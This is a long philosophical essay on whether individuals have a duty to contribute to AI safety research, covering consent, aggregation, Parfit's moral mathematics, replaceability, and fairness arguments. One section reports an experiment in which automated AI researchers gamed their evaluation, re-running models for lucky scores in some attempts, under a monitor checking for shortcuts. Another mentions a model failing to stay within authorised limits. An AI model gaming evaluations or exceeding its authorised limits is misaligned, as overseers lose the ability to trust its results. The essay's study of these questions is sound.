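Safety problems do sometimes delay a release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. Someone who fixed that problem would probably help OpenAI release the model sooner. But there is no reason to think that Astra would end disease, so delaying it by a month doesn't lead to five million preventable deaths. The argument about lives lost to delay concerns a system that nobody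 has built, and it is hard to know which of today's safety problems would delay that system.

Safety research can also be a reason to go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also from September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Extra time is useful only if people do something with it, and safety researchers are the obvious people to do so. An engineer who joined them during a slowdown would contribute a great deal without making beneficial AI arrive any sooner.

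Other safety researchers only find out how dangerous a system is. Bostrom models this with a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk fails one time in five. Such a test can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but a very dangerous system will keep failing it. The results let developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it doesn't. As Bostrom points out, the results are valuable only if the people deciding when to launch are willing to act on them.

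So step 3 should really say that your help would make it more likely that people get the benefits at all. This is a better reason to work on safety, and it doesn't depend on counting the deaths in each day of delay. (Whether one person's help makes a noticeable difference is a separate problem.)

### Who agreed to take the risk?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to weighing lives in this way when the people concerned haven't agreed to the gamble. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) opens with a taxi driver who asks a family of three whether he should jump a rising bridge, which would save them five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would refuse. Unlike the driver, AI companies haven't asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

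Häggström asks for democratic consent rather than a veto for every one of those people, because individual vetoes would block any large project. Democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also thinks Bostrom ignores what people want. He doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

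A defender of Bostrom could reply that a surgeon can work out the odds of an operation without deciding to operate, and that the patient needs those odds in order to consent. Waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it, and a woman with terminal cancer might reasonably object that she had no say in a pause. The taxi case also makes the gamble look less reasonable than it is, because the family would gain only five minutes. A closer analogy is an ambulance driver considering whether to jump the bridge with several patients on board, some of whom will die if they get to hospital late.

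Even so, if the patients are awake and the driver could ask them, I doubt that he may jump without asking. Many of us also think killing people is worse than failing to save them, which would make an unauthorised launch worse than an unauthorised delay.

The objection applies much more to launching superintelligence than to safety research. Nobody needs the world's permission to find out whether a model is dangerous. But consent limits what the argument against delay could require. If a company would wrong people by launching without their consent, nobody can have a duty to help it do so, however many lives a successful launch would save. A safety researcher may also need to consider whether a company will use her results to reduce the risk or to justify a launch it was already planning.

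### Do future people count?

Bostrom's two papers reach such different answers mainly because they count different people. The 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, which includes only what is good or bad for people who exist or will exist anyway, while the 2003 paper takes an impersonal view, which also includes the value of lives that may or may not come to exist.

The choice changes the arithmetic enormously. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, over a million times the present population. If extinction costs that many lives, the added extinction risk that would cancel the benefit of getting AI a year sooner drops from 0.76 percentage points to about six in a billion. On the impersonal view, then, almost any useful safety work justifies a year's delay.

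People who hold the person-affecting view can reply that nobody suffers by never being born. A couple who decide against having a child may miss out themselves, but they deprive no child of anything. Yet it is hard to believe that extinction would be no worse than eight billion separate deaths. Most of us want our grandchildren to have children and humanity to carry on after us. A person-affecting view could give weight to those wishes, because existing people hold them, but Bostrom's models leave them out. Häggström cares about future generations, but he has come to see them as a distraction in arguments about AI, because the risk to people alive now is reason enough to act.

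The impersonal view strengthens the case for a duty to help by making the benefits of safety research far larger. But nearly all of the extra benefit goes to people who will never exist if the research fails, and it is hard to see how failing to help would wrong them. Someone who thinks we have a duty to bring about a long and happy future therefore has to say that we can act wrongly without wronging anybody in particular.

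### Do small chances add up?

Suppose a year of an engineer's work would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a billion. Across 8.2 billion people, that would save about eight lives on average, which seems worth a year of work. But each person's chance of survival would rise by only one in a billion, which is about the risk of death that an average person runs every four seconds. No individual could reasonably demand a year of the engineer's life for such a small reduction in their own risk.

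The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a reason to take the second way of counting seriously. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that many people are watching. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however large the audience is, because each viewer can object only on her own behalf, and missing fifteen minutes of football is far less bad than what Jones is suffering.

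If we treat the engineer's case in the same way, her year outweighs anyone's four seconds of risk, so she may keep it. One reply is that this misdescribes the other side's loss, because if the catastrophe happens, each victim loses a whole life, however unlikely that was. We also expect governments to pay for safer roads even though each driver gains only a slightly better chance of survival. That example is only limited help, because drivers share the cost through their taxes, while the engineer alone would give up a year.

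Some philosophers take a middle position called limited aggregation, on which we may add up smaller claims only if each is serious enough to compare with the claim on the other side. Enough people losing a leg might outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could. This doesn't settle the engineer's case, because defenders of limited aggregation disagree about whether to compare a year of work with a death, which is certainly serious enough, or with a one-in-a-billion chance of death, which probably isn't.

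A worse problem with adding everything up without limit is that it can favor killing most people. Bostrom notes that his *x* could stand for the share of people the launch kills, rather than the chance that it kills everyone. Launching superintelligence would then raise average life expectancy even if it were certain to kill 96% of us, because the remaining 4% would live for 1,400 years each, an average of 56 years across the whole population. Hardly anyone would accept that. Bostrom doesn't recommend it, and his later models give less weight to very long lives, but the example shows that a larger total isn't enough to determine what people owe one another.

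Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this deserves serious weight, but he won't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about how to weigh a tiny probability of a huge loss. The same doubt applies to asking the engineer to give up a year for a one-in-a-billion improvement, and the engineer would also have to trust someone else's figure.

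### When would it be wrong not to help?

Suppose all of these problems have answers. Beneficial AI would save millions of people, safety research would make it more likely to arrive, and a biologist could make a real difference by joining a safety institute. She becomes a schoolteacher instead. Years later, a man dies of a disease one week before beneficial AI cures it.

It would have been very good if she had joined the institute, and the man's family may wish she had. But it's hard to see how she wronged him. She didn't make him ill or promise to help him, and he had no more claim on her than on thousands of other people who could have done the same work. We don't usually accuse teachers of wronging cancer patients by not becoming oncologists, even though more oncologists would save lives.

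Singer would say this only shows how lax our usual standards are. The passer-by at the pond has made the child no promise either, and she still has to wade in. But she can see the child, she knows she can save him, and doing so will only muddy her trousers. The biologist would have to give up her chosen career for an uncertain effect on people nobody can identify. Higher stakes may justify asking more of her, though it is hard to say how much more, and they wouldn't by themselves entitle anyone to threaten her.

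The benefits of AI could make safety research an excellent way for her to meet her general duty to help others, but that duty is imperfect, so she may meet it through a malaria charity instead. The man's family would have a complaint against her in particular only if something connected her to them beyond the good she could have done, such as a risk she had helped create.

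## Can one person's contribution be too small to matter?

The biologist who became a schoolteacher could have made a real difference to AI safety, but few people can be confident that the same is true of them. An engineer considering giving away a tenth of her salary, or a voter considering signing a petition, may reasonably expect that doing so would make no difference to how well advanced AI turns out. If she is right, her sacrifice would achieve nothing, and it is hard to see how she could have a duty to make it.

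### The Sunday drive

The best-known version of this objection is about climate change. In *It's Not My Fault*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) asks whether it is wrong to drive an SUV that burns a lot of petrol just for fun on a Sunday afternoon. He argues that the drive doesn't cause climate change or any of its harms, so causing harm can't be a reason why he must stay at home. He then considers other moral principles that might forbid the drive and finds none he can defend. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defend the same conclusion against later critics in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*

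Sinnott-Armstrong still allows that it is morally better not to waste petrol, that we should praise people who don't, and that people who regularly waste it should perhaps feel guilty. The last concession fits poorly with the rest of his view, because on Mill's account a person who deserves a guilty conscience has failed in a duty.

Someone who declines to help with AI safety seems to have an even better defence than the driver, since she adds nothing to the danger. Political campaigning has the same problem. As Julia Nefsky points out in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, a government will probably make the same decision with or without one more signature on a petition.

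The philosopher Mark Budolfson defends the principle behind the objection, that you aren't required to do something you know would be both burdensome and futile. Few people would disagree. Most replies deny that helping is futile, and Nefsky argues that it can have a point even when it makes no difference.

### Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes five mistakes about acts like these. One is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. *Philosophy Now* retells two of his rescue cases to show why this is wrong. In the first, four rescuers are enough to save a hundred people, and you could either join them or save ten people elsewhere. Your share as a fifth rescuer would be 20 lives, but the hundred will live without your help, so you should save the ten. In the second, the rescue of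 a hundred people fails unless you and three others all take part, and you could instead save 50 people by yourself. Your share of the joint rescue would be only 25 lives, but you should join it because the hundred will die if you don't.

Another mistake is to ignore what several acts do together. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot changed whether he died, but both people acted wrongly. Some philosophers answer the no-difference objection similarly, by assigning the duty to everyone together. It is also a mistake to ignore small chances, because an act with a 0.002% chance of saving a million lives saves 20 on average.

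The last two mistakes are to ignore very small effects on many people and to ignore effects that nobody can perceive. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. After a thousand presses, the victims are in agony. The average press must therefore add a thousandth of that agony to each victim, which is as much pain in total as fully torturing one of them. So if a safety researcher makes eight billion people very slightly safer, nobody can dismiss her work just because no single person would notice it. Scanlon's example of the engineer and the television viewers raised the question of whether we may add up such small benefits.

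### Chances of tipping the balance

Parfit's torturers each do a little harm. In other cases, most acts do no harm and a few do a great deal. Shelly Kagan calls these "triggering cases" in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens die, but one in every 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know where she comes in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so on average she causes one.

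The blog post *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) makes a related point against Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong. Suppose a large quantity of greenhouse gas does harm that a smaller quantity would not. If there is a minimum quantity that does this harm, the molecule that brings the total up to that minimum makes a difference to whether the harm occurs.

Budolfson objects that real systems have slack. A shop that throws away unsold chickens may order the same number whether or not one customer buys one, so her chance of affecting an order could be far below 1 in 25. Nefsky reports Budolfson's similar argument that if one car trip takes the world over a harmful emissions threshold, other people's emissions would have done so an imperceptible moment later.

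The philosopher John Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a tiny change in timing can alter where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that such a change is as likely to prevent harm as to cause it, so the two chances cancel out. She thinks a better reply is that global emissions may peak and then fall. If the peak were exactly at a threshold, one fewer trip would have kept the world below it. She therefore accepts that a single trip has some chance of making a difference, though perhaps too small a chance to outweigh the pleasure of the drive.

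Small delays may matter more in AI safety, because research can arrive too late to be of use. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5,000 researchers will solve a safety problem in ten years and that each adds equally to their speed. Without one of them, the solution would arrive about 17 hours later. That matters only if a company launches a dangerous system during those 17 hours. If the launch is equally likely to come at any moment in a ten-year period that includes those hours, the chance of this is 1 in 5,000, which is small but well worth removing if the launch would cause a catastrophe. But if the field has more good applicants than posts, someone else would do the missing researcher's work, so there might be no delay at all, and Budolfson's objection would be much stronger.

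### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky raises a different objection to expected value, using two drivers. Ms Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV for fun most Sundays. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat, does without air conditioning and occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods to go hiking. If one of Green's trips produces the same emissions and pleasure as one of Lavish's, then judged by expected value either both trips are wrong, which seems far too strict on Green, or both are acceptable, which excuses Lavish.

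The same problem arises with safety research. Two engineers could do equal good by testing models this Saturday, even though one has done so every weekend for a year and the other has never helped. Most of us would blame only the second for not helping this time. Nefsky concludes that we need an "imperfect" view of such obligations. If the duty to help with AI safety is imperfect, as Mill thought the duty of charity was, what someone has to do this Saturday can depend on what she has already done.

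In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky also denies that an act has to make a difference to have a point. Roughly, a person can help bring about an outcome if, when she acts, it might still fail to happen partly because too few people act as she does. Someone who joins Parfit's rescue after four others are in place doesn't help, because the rescue can no longer fail for lack of rescuers. AI safety research probably passes this test, since a catastrophe could happen partly because too few people worked to prevent it. But the test doesn't measure how strong a reason a person has. If an engineer could be fairly sure of saving a life by paying for mosquito nets, she seems to have a better reason to do that than to join an effort that would probably have the same result without her.

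### How much does one more researcher add?

How much one person is likely to add depends on how research makes progress. Some safety work has thresholds, as when a testing team needs one more member to finish before a model's release. Other work accumulates steadily, with each test revealing a few more flaws. A large part of the progress may come from a few discoveries. Suppose ten people out of 5,000 make all the discoveries that matter. A newcomer who can't tell whether she will be one of them has a 1 in 500 chance of making a very large contribution, so her expected contribution is the same as if everyone contributed equally. But if someone else would have made her discovery a year later, she only makes it happen a year sooner.

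Real research is probably a mixture of all three. The average contribution is also likely to fall as a field grows, because people tend to work on the most promising questions first. As an invented example, if 5,000 researchers together reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point, then with 8.2 billion people alive they would save 82 million lives in expectation, an average of 16,400 per researcher.

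That average is tempting to put on a recruitment poster, but it is a share of the total, the figure that misled Parfit's rescuers. Someone deciding whether to join needs to know her marginal contribution, meaning the difference that one more person makes. Suppose the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, *n*:

benefit = *k* × ln(*n*)

On this curve, each doubling of the field adds the same amount, so going from 2,500 researchers to 5,000 does as much good as going from 1,250 to 2,500. For 5,000 researchers to save 82 million lives, *k* must be 82 million ÷ ln(5,000), or about 9.6 million. The last person to join then adds *k* × (ln 5,000 − ln 4,999), or about 1,900 lives. If there was a 90% chance that an equally good person would have taken her post, and it would otherwise have stayed empty, she adds about 190 lives on average.

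| Assumed cut in risk from all 5,000 | Average per researcher | Last to join | Last to join, if usually replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 16,400 | 1,900 | 190 |
| 0.1 points | 1,640 | 190 | 19 |
| 0.001 points | 16 | 1.9 | 0.19 |

Saving 190 lives would be an extraordinary achievement, but the figure depends entirely on the assumption that the whole field reduces the risk by one percentage point, which nobody has measured. If the field reduces it by only a thousandth of a point, the last researcher saves less than a fifth of a life, and an ordinary donor to a malaria charity could probably save more.

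The logarithm is also an assumption. It can't be right for a very small field, since ln(1) is zero and a lone researcher would achieve nothing. But on any curve that flattens out, a person's contribution depends on how many others have already joined. The lower count for 2025 was roughly 1,100 researchers. With that many instead of 5,000, one more would add about 8,700 lives on the same curve. So someone who says the field has enough people without her needs to know how many it has.

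### Would someone else have done it?

The last column of the table uses an argument from the philosopher William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). Someone who takes a job at a charity often displaces another applicant who would have done it almost as well. If she instead takes a highly paid job and gives much of her salary to the charity, it probably wouldn't have received that money otherwise. MacAskill concludes that she may do more good by donating, even if some people disapprove of how she earns the money.

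80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, promoted this argument but later decided that it had put too much weight on it. The applicant who loses out may take another safety job or do something just as useful elsewhere, and that work is part of the difference the successful applicant makes. Employers who receive more good applications may also hire more people. So someone who takes a post that another person wanted might still add nearly a whole person's work to the field.

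How replaceable a contributor is depends largely on what the field is short of. Many technical fellowships turn away nearly all their applicants, so a typical fellow could probably drop out without the programme losing much. A senior researcher who can supervise others may be filling a post that would otherwise stay empty. A donor is replaceable if another donor was about to fund the same grant.

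Critics also doubt that replaceability settles what a person ought to do. Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. George hates such weapons but knows that a keener chemist will take the job if he refuses. Williams thought it a mistake to treat George's own part in the work as just one more consequence to weigh. Replaceability can also fail to excuse someone who does nothing. A lifeguard who stays in his chair because a strong swimmer is already on her way has made no difference to the drowning child, but he has still neglected his duty. But the lifeguard took on that duty with the job, and most people have never agreed to do anything about AI.

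### When AI systems can do the research

If one person doesn't do a piece of safety research, an AI system may soon do it instead. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment on ten faults in language models, such as deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each fault, five copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and posted the result for the others to build on.

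A method's score on each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) was the fraction it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.05), or 20%, while the ordinary average would be 42.5%. The copies never saw the test questions, and a monitor checked their code for shortcuts such as copying a stronger model's answers.

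The top method for every fault also improved results on a benchmark that the copies didn't know about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical safety research had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. Starting from a human idea didn't help the copies. Each copy cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

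The comparison was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as direct. The humans had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated score is the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. That check was fairly weak. The winning methods made models worse at following instructions for all ten faults, by about 10 to 12 percentage points for five of them, and still passed because the samples were too small to rule out chance. The copies also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running the same model to try to get a lucky score, though none of these attempts became a reported result. The research was done through a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which sells the model that did so well.

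More importantly, the copies could work only on faults that somebody already knew how to measure. For harder problems, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated researchers will make systematic mistakes that nobody detects. Training them to satisfy human reviewers leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and they may make arguments that no human can evaluate. Because the systems share data and training methods, they may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between ten of them could be much weaker evidence than agreement between ten people. Checking their output is already difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes projects at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes, and researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened.

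Automation could therefore make an additional human researcher either less or more valuable. Suppose AI systems did the work of 45,000 researchers and could replace humans at every task. On the logarithmic curve, the last human to join a field of 5,000 would add about 190 lives instead of 1,900, even before we allow for other applicants. But if the AI systems produced more results than people could check, an additional competent checker might be worth more than before. Researchers at Anthropic concluded from an earlier experiment that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. A student who plans to spend four years learning to fix faults that benchmarks already measure may find that this skill is no longer needed.

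### Could the work make things worse?

The calculations so far assume that safety research reduces risk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that it could increase it. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk can't prevent the fall and will only let her climb high enough to die from it. Their argument about AI has four premises:

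1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. They offer the argument partly as a puzzle, because its conclusion is so hard to believe, but they also think it is difficult to refute.

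Much depends on the first premise. Suppose an early failure would kill a million people and a later one three million. If the later failure is certain, postponing the early one leads to two million more deaths. But if the extra time gives researchers a better than two-in-three chance of preventing the later failure, postponing saves lives on average.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that researchers could do this. They argue that safety measures depend on fallible people, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, while a powerful system can do enormous damage without being precise. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, they argue, danger would sooner or later exceed safety for a while. These are good reasons not to rely on safety measures working forever, but they don't show that failure is certain. If the risk were 1% this year and halved every year after that, the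 total risk over all future time would be less than 2%. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that no real safety measure improves so steadily. They may be right, but people can reasonably disagree about that prediction.

The third premise is true of only some safety work. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that training models on human feedback has arguably been crucial to the models' commercial success, so such training is a lot like chalk. A test that convinces a company not to release a model is more like talking the climber into coming down. Cappelen and colleagues themselves allow that some measures resemble handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab if she slips. An argument against chalk gives a researcher a reason to choose her projects carefully, and perhaps to refuse some, but it doesn't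 excuse her from helping.

Sterri and Skjelbred also discuss an argument by Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggest that humanity may need to ban advanced AI research to survive. People are unlikely to support a ban until they have seen AI do serious harm, so safety work that prevents smaller accidents could make a ban less likely. On this argument, it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

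Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people be seriously harmed for a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that the plan would work. An accident would have to be alarming enough to unite the world but not so bad that it was too late to act, and a dangerous system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. They would rather use anger at mass unemployment caused by AI to build support for a ban. This may mean encouraging faster automation in the short run, and they admit that this approach is ethically dubious too.

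Both plans are strategies for a movement rather than for one person. Sterri and Skjelbred say they treat the AI safety community as close to a single agent whose members all follow the plan. If a single engineer stopped testing models, she wouldn't bring a ban noticeably closer, but the flaw she would have found might hurt somebody. People who oppose safety work on these grounds therefore also face the no-difference objection. A ban also wouldn't make the research pointless, because Sterri and Skjelbred count a temporary halt as a ban, and one use of a halt would be to give safety researchers more time.

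### What would a duty to try require?

Since hardly anyone can know in advance that she will make a difference, a duty to contribute would have to be a duty to try. Björnsson attributes a similar view to activists, who think that each person should help as best she can, at least when the chance of largely solving the problem is high enough. If Cappelen and colleagues were right that disaster is certain, the chance might be too low, but at present nobody knows enough to say that it is.

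Someone with a duty to try would have to make a reasonable effort to find out whether her help would add anything. She could ask an institute which posts it has failed to fill, or whether it would rather have her money than her time. If she applied for a fellowship and lost out to someone equally good, she would have tried, even though she contributed nothing. If she never asked because she preferred not to know, she couldn't use Budolfson's principle as an excuse, since it covers only people who know their help would be futile.

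She would also have to consider whether the project might make AI more dangerous, and change her plans if the evidence changed. A researcher who has spent years fixing faults that Claude can now fix in an afternoon may need to switch to checking Claude's work. An engineer who learns that a testing team has more volunteers than it can supervise may spend her Saturdays on other things, at least until the team runs short of money.

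## Is it unfair to leave the work to others?

Suppose an engineer is right that a team of volunteers testing AI models would get the same results without her. The volunteers could still object that she is taking advantage of them, because they give up their Saturdays while she gives up nothing, and any safety they produce protects her as much as it protects them. This objection doesn't depend on how much difference she would make.

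### The principle of fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart put this complaint in general terms in 1955. He argued that people who limit their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. In 1964 the political philosopher John Rawls added several conditions, which Simmons examines in *Justification and Legitimacy*. The scheme must be just and benefit its members. Its success must depend on nearly everyone cooperating, and cooperating must take some sacrifice. It must also be possible for a person who knows that the others will do their part to enjoy the benefits without doing hers. Under these conditions, if she has accepted the benefits, she has a duty not to free ride on the others.

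Simmons thinks some of these conditions are stricter than fairness requires. Suppose a town keeps up its water pressure by forbidding residents to water their lawns in the evening, although the pressure would hold even if half of them did. A resident who waters hers does no harm, but she still treats her neighbours unfairly because they are holding back and she isn't. If Simmons is right, someone can owe a contribution even when it makes no difference, which gives the fairness argument a large advantage over arguments based on the good a contribution would do.

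He also sees no need for the scheme to have formal rules. AI safety has no rules about who should contribute what, and no membership list. A more serious problem is that many people in the field aren't making a sacrifice. Holden Karnofsky said he didn't mind losing anything he gave up when he left finance to start GiveWell, and a safety researcher with a large salary and work she loves is in much the same position. If her neighbour does nothing about AI, it is hard to see how he is exploiting her. Volunteers, donors and researchers who took a pay cut have a better complaint.

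### The neighbourhood loudspeakers

*Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* (Klosko 1987) tries to answer the best-known objection to the principle, which comes from Robert Nozick. In his example, your 364 neighbours start a public-address system, and each of them runs it for one day, playing music and reading the news. You have sometimes listened and enjoyed it, but you would rather have no broadcasts at all than give up a day to run them. Nozick thinks you don't have to take your turn when your day comes. He argues that people can't simply give you a benefit and then demand payment for it, whether they act alone or as a group. In another of his examples, the neighbours take turns sweeping the street, and he thinks someone who refuses to take a turn doesn't have to "imagine dirt" whenever she crosses it.

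A person who has never helped with AI safety could similarly say that a few thousand people decided for themselves that this work needed doing, and now want everyone else to take a turn.

One reply is that accepting a benefit differs from merely receiving it. Simmons imagines that a mad doctor kidnaps him and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and more intelligent. He has benefited without accepting anything. The difference is easy to see when people can refuse the benefit. If four people dig a well and a fifth comes to it for water, he has accepted the water and owes a share of the work. The difference is harder to see with a public good, which reaches people whatever they do. As Klosko explains, Simmons thinks a person accepts such a good only if she has certain attitudes and beliefs, including the knowledge that it comes from other people's cooperation.

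By that test, few people have accepted the benefits of AI safety research, because most have never heard of it. A man who uses a chatbot every day has accepted the chatbot, but he probably thinks of its refusal to explain how to make a poison as part of the product. Those who pass mostly follow the field already and are glad it exists. Oddly, this means that an engineer who is grateful for the protection owes something, while a colleague who gets the same protection but has never thought about it does not.

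### Goods that nobody can do without

Klosko thinks that Nozick's examples persuade us mainly because the benefits are so small. Nobody needs a neighbourhood radio show, for example. He imagines a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre everyone in it. The inhabitants set up compulsory military service, but one man ignores it because he would prefer to get on with his life. The man never agreed to the scheme, but Klosko has little doubt that he ought to serve, unless he has a strong excuse such as bad health. Likewise, a driver in a place with dangerous smog ought to fit pollution controls to his car, and people whose crops depend on scarce water ought to stop watering their lawns.

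On this view, someone can owe a contribution to a public good she never chose if three conditions hold. The good must be worth what people give up to provide it. It must be "presumptively beneficial", meaning that we can assume people need it for a satisfactory life, as Klosko (2020) explains in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*. And the scheme that provides it must distribute benefits and burdens fairly. Because she never asked to join, the scheme's members have to show that all three conditions hold.

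Protection from an AI catastrophe meets the second condition, since physical security is one of Klosko's examples. Research that stops a chatbot from inventing restaurant reviews doesn't meet it, and neither do most of the gains people hope for from beneficial AI, because people led satisfactory lives without them. The argument from fairness therefore covers less of the field than the argument from benefits.

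The first condition requires the benefits to be clearly greater than the burdens for the community as a whole. Klosko thinks no citizen of the small city of Melos had a duty to join the resistance when Athens threatened it, because the Melians had so little chance against the overwhelming Athenian force. He says the same of the defenders of the Alamo: "Hopeless causes require volunteers." If Cappelen and colleagues are right that an AI disaster is certain, safety research might also be a hopeless cause.

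Shulman and Thornley give more favorable figures. They estimate that their package of measures against catastrophe would cost each American about $1,210 and be worth about $1,960 to them. Someone who paid their share when nobody else did would get almost none of that benefit, but to judge fairness we compare their share of the cost with what they gain from the whole package.

A benefit of $1,960 does not clearly justify a cost of $1,210 when so much of the estimate is guesswork. But the AI part of the package would cost at most $10 billion over ten years, or about $30 for each American, so it would be worth the money if it produced more than about 1.5% of the package's benefit. Someone who distrusts the larger calculation might still accept this narrower argument.

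### The debate in medicine

The closest parallel is in medicine, where John Harris argued in 2005 that we have a moral duty to support research and, when researchers need us, to take part in it. He reasoned that medical research prevents serious harm, and that we should prevent such harm when we reasonably can. He also argued that fairness requires us to contribute, since nearly all of us benefit from research that other people made possible.

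Iain Brassington replied in *John Harris' argument for a duty to research* (2007) that neither appeal establishes a duty. He argued that people who never volunteer for a trial aren't free riders, because they pay for their treatment through taxes or insurance. In *Free Riders and Pious Sons* (2008), Chan and Harris answered that a contribution has to be large enough. If a ride costs £10 and you pay 50p, you haven't paid your way. You have to contribute a fair share of what the research system needs, which may be more or less than the cost of your own treatment.

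A chatbot subscriber who pays $20 a month might likewise say that they already pay for safety. By Glass.ai's disputed count, a little over 3% of company staff work on safety. If the same share of the subscription goes to safety, the subscriber contributes about 70 cents a month. Nobody has a good estimate of how much safety research we need, so we can't tell whether 70 cents is too little.

Brassington also describes two housemates, Jack and Meg, who have different standards of cleanliness. Meg always cleans the kitchen, and Brassington says Jack doesn't wrong her by leaving it to her, because she would have cleaned it anyway. Chan and Harris point out that Jack could excuse himself from paying rent in the same way, since Meg would probably cover his half to avoid eviction. In AI safety, someone who honestly thinks AI is harmless is like Jack in the kitchen, because other people are working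 to a standard he doesn't share. Someone who worries about AI but trusts more conscientious people to deal with it is like Jack with the rent.

Medical research also needs subjects as well as money, so Chan and Harris think some people may have to take part in person. They imagine a beach where everyone has helped to pay for a lifeguard, who has wandered off. When a swimmer gets into trouble, the people on the beach can't excuse themselves by saying they have already paid. Similarly, we might think we pay governments and companies to keep AI safe, but if they neglect the job, somebody else still has to do it.

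Most of us, however, can't do AI safety research. Chan and Harris say that someone who can't swim may find other ways to meet her social obligations, and that each person's share should reflect how hard it is for her to contribute. They add that one rescuer may be enough, and that a crowd of rescuers would get in each other's way. AI safety fellowships have a similar crowding problem, because willing beginners far outnumber the senior people available to supervise them.

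Brassington also objects that the appeals to rescue and fairness undermine each other. A rescuer doesn't expect repayment, so the person she saves is a free rider whom nobody should blame. Chan and Harris reply that the rescued person owes her rescuer nothing extra but should be ready to rescue others. By the same reasoning, if safety researchers prevented a disaster, we wouldn't be personally indebted to them, but we would owe support to the kind of work that had saved us.

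*Defending the duty to research?* (2010), a rejoinder to Chan and Harris, finds their defence too weak to establish a duty. One question it raises is how reasons to act relate to obligations. That question is a problem for anyone who argues from fairness to a duty to support AI safety. If I have benefited from your work, I may well have a reason to help you, but you need a stronger claim before you can blame me for not helping.

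### From shared knowledge to a shared duty

Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer (2009), in *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research*, agree with Harris that there is a duty to participate but disagree with his reasons. They describe John, who has a chronic illness. His doctor tells him about a trial that would assign him at random to the standard treatment or a new one, and nobody knows which is better. He would need extra blood tests and scans. On the usual view, it would be good of John to join but not wrong of him to refuse. Schaefer and colleagues think it would be wrong to refuse, unless the burdens or risks are excessive.

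They don't think a general duty to do good can explain this. Such a duty would also require John to give away much of his money, and to join even a dangerous trial if society would benefit enough. A more modest duty to help now and then would be reasonable, but John could meet it by giving to charity. Singer's principle has the same problem when people apply it to AI safety.

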